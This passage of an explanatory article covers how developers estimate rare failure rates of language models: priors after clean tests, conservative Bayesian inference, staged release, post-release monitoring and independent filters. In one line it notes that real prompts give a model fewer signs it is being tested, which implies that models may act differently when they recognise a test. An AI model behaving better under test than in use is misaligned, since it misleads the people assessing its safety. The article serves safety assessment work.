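The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate. A developer may prefer to know the chance that nothing goes wrong in the next N uses, and calculating that takes a prior, which is a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. Suppose that every rate p from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. A rate of p produces n clean tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of N further clean uses is

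∫(1 − p)^(n+N) dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If N = n, the chance is about one half. Littlewood and Strigini derive the same result for continuous operation: after any period without failure, there is an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. After 10,000 clean tests, the chance of no failure in the next 10 million uses is only about 0.001.

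That answer depends heavily on the prior. The table keeps the same 10,000 clean tests and changes only what the developer believed beforehand.

| Belief before testing | Chance of no failure in the next 10 million uses |
| --- | --- |
| All rates equally likely | 0.1% |
| 1% chance that the rate is zero, otherwise all rates equally likely | 99.0% |
| 50% chance that the rate is zero, otherwise all rates equally likely | 99.99% |
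| 50% chance that the rate is zero, otherwise the least favourable belief | 50.2% |
| 1% chance that the rate is zero, otherwise the least favourable belief | 1.0% |

Assigning a 1% prior probability to the model never failing raises the answer from 0.1% to 99%. The uniform prior puts nearly all its weight on failure rates that 10,000 tests would have exposed, so when no test produces a failure, nearly all the remaining probability is on a rate of zero.

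The last two rows use the same chance of a zero rate but assume the worst about the remainder. The worst case is a rate of roughly one in a million. A model with that rate passes 10,000 tests about 99% of the time and then almost certainly fails within 10 million uses. The clean tests can't distinguish it from a perfect model, so the developer ends up about as confident as before. (Ordinary sampling gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so for a language model "zero" should mean "too rare to matter".)

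In a similar example, Littlewood and Strigini ask what an engineer must already believe to conclude, after a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, that it has an even chance of running for a million hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion gives the system a 46% chance before any testing.

A good record with earlier models gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has produced n safe models out of n, and all success rates seemed equally likely at first, the chance that the next model is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe models, that chance is 86%, assuming the sixth is no different in kind.

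### Conservative Bayesian inference

Since the prior matters so much, a developer shouldn't choose one for mathematical convenience. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that an assessor can rarely justify a full prior but can often justify a single statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Infinitely many priors are consistent with such a statement, so conservative Bayesian inference uses the least favourable result across all of them, as in the last two rows of the table.

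This caution requires much more testing. With a uniform prior, it takes 4,602 clean tests to reach a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will also be clean. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, kept only three facts from that prior: the probabilities that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. With only those facts, the same claim takes 46,861 clean tests. If one test fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320, and under some partial beliefs about the failure rate, no number of later successes is enough.

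They also recall a rule about repairs that would apply to a model retrained after a failure. Keeping the failure in the count and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more cautious than discarding the old results and starting the count again.

The method is conservative only if its assumptions hold. The formulas above assume that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when the tests may be correlated and other evidence is weak, a longer run without failures can justify less confidence. Strongly dependent tests tend to produce long runs without failures even when the failure rate is high.

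The method's starting confidence must come from evidence other than the test. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues base this confidence on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. An equivalent is harder to find for a language model. A developer can prove that a filter blocks a list of words, but not that it blocks every way of explaining how to make a poison.

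### Releasing in stages and watching

Another response is to release a new system gradually, so that safe operation at each stage provides evidence for moving to a larger one, as *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes.

Under the uniform-prior formula, keeping the chance of a failure in each stage of a release below 10% limits the next stage to one-ninth of all the clean use so far. Growing from 10,000 uses to a billion then takes about 110 stages. The chance of completing them all without a failure is one in 100,000, the same as for a single release, because the stages' chances multiply to that figure. The advantage of staging is that the developer can stop after the first failure instead of the ten-thousandth. This helps a lot if one failure is tolerable but very little if one is a catastrophe, and early users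 bear the risk in both cases.

Monitoring after release provides evidence that no test can. If a judge that misses no failures reads a billion real answers and finds none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate falls to three in a billion. Real prompts also give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, refitting the curve as data arrive, and forecasting how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. If near misses are more common or more severe than forecast, the developer can act before a catastrophe.

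### When two methods disagree by a factor of 1,000

Suppose a developer expects a billion queries and has two estimates of the probability of failure per query. Method A fits one smooth tail and gives 10⁻¹¹. Method B allows for a second, rarer kind of failure and gives 10⁻⁸. Each failure would cause $100 million of harm, and a safeguard that would prevent all failures costs $50 million.

| | Method A | Method B |
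| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected failures | 0.01 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1% | 99.995% |
| Expected harm without the safeguard | $1 million | $1 billion |

If A is right, buying the safeguard is a false alarm that wastes $49 million. If B is right, going without it is a false reassurance that costs an extra $950 million. The developer should therefore buy the safeguard if B has more than about a 5% chance of being right:

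49 / (49 + 950) ≈ 0.049

Expected harm depends on the ordinary average of the probabilities. If both methods are equally credible, that average is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the expected harm is $500 million, nearly all of it from B's estimate. Averaging on a logarithmic scale instead gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.3 expected failures. This understates the expected harm at $32 million and makes the safeguard look too expensive.

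The upper end of an interval matters more than the point estimate for the same reason. Suppose an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ has a 95% interval from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The average probability is then 16 times the point estimate, and about two-thirds of that average comes from the 2.5% chance that the true value lies above the interval.

The interval usually leaves out the chance that the method itself is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose safety assessments were badly mistaken. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggest the conservative rule of assuming that the system fails whenever a key assumption is false. Under that rule, even a 1% doubt that the tail is smooth would outweigh method A's entire estimate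 when extrapolating to a billion queries.

Overestimates also cause problems, such as the false alarms and wasted auditing effort that Parulekar and Liu mention. A developer whose decision already accounts for the greater harm of false reassurance, as above, should not also inflate the estimate, because that counts the same caution twice.

More testing can sometimes settle the matter. About 300 million outputs without a failure would rule out method B's estimate with 95% confidence, though they would not confirm method A's, and the testing might cost less than the safeguard. If the harm is too great to price sensibly, the developer can instead limit the chance of any failure. To keep that chance below 1% over a billion queries, the failure rate must be below 10⁻¹¹, and confirming this by direct testing would take about 300 billion outputs without a failure.

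### Numbers in actual release decisions

OpenAI measures some failure rates before release, but only for fairly common behaviours. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method that Williams and colleagues tested and reports that the method's results have informed deployment decisions. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate observed later. For its launch decisions and system cards (the safety documents it publishes with a model), OpenAI also uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave.

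The simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, a behaviour that rare would occur about 13,000 times a day. For rarer failures, OpenAI relies on adversarial tests, red-teaming and targeted analysis of tail risks.

Outside bodies have no access to the private conversations that such a simulation replays, but they could start from public ones. When OpenAI tried this with WildChat, a public collection of chats, 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of 11 of those in real use. That is accurate enough to detect a large change in a common behaviour, but the method provides no information about a failure too rare to appear in the collection.

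Regulators of older technologies have also had to deal with failure rates they could not measure. The guidelines for certifying aircraft software that Littlewood and Strigini examined in 1993 prescribed good engineering practice instead of a numerical limit on software errors, because no method of estimating those errors was reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini objected that following good practice does not show that a system meets the very low failure rate the aircraft needs.

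British nuclear guidelines of the same period took the opposite approach and capped the reliability that could be claimed for safety-critical software at one failure in 10,000 demands, however well it had tested. A plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. A language model developer could similarly assume a failure rate no lower than direct tests support, and add an independent filter to reduce the risk further. If the model fails once in 100,000 queries and the filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000, the combined rate is 10⁻⁸. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that separately built programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the filter misses one in ten of the harmful answers that this model actually gives, the combined rate is 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher.
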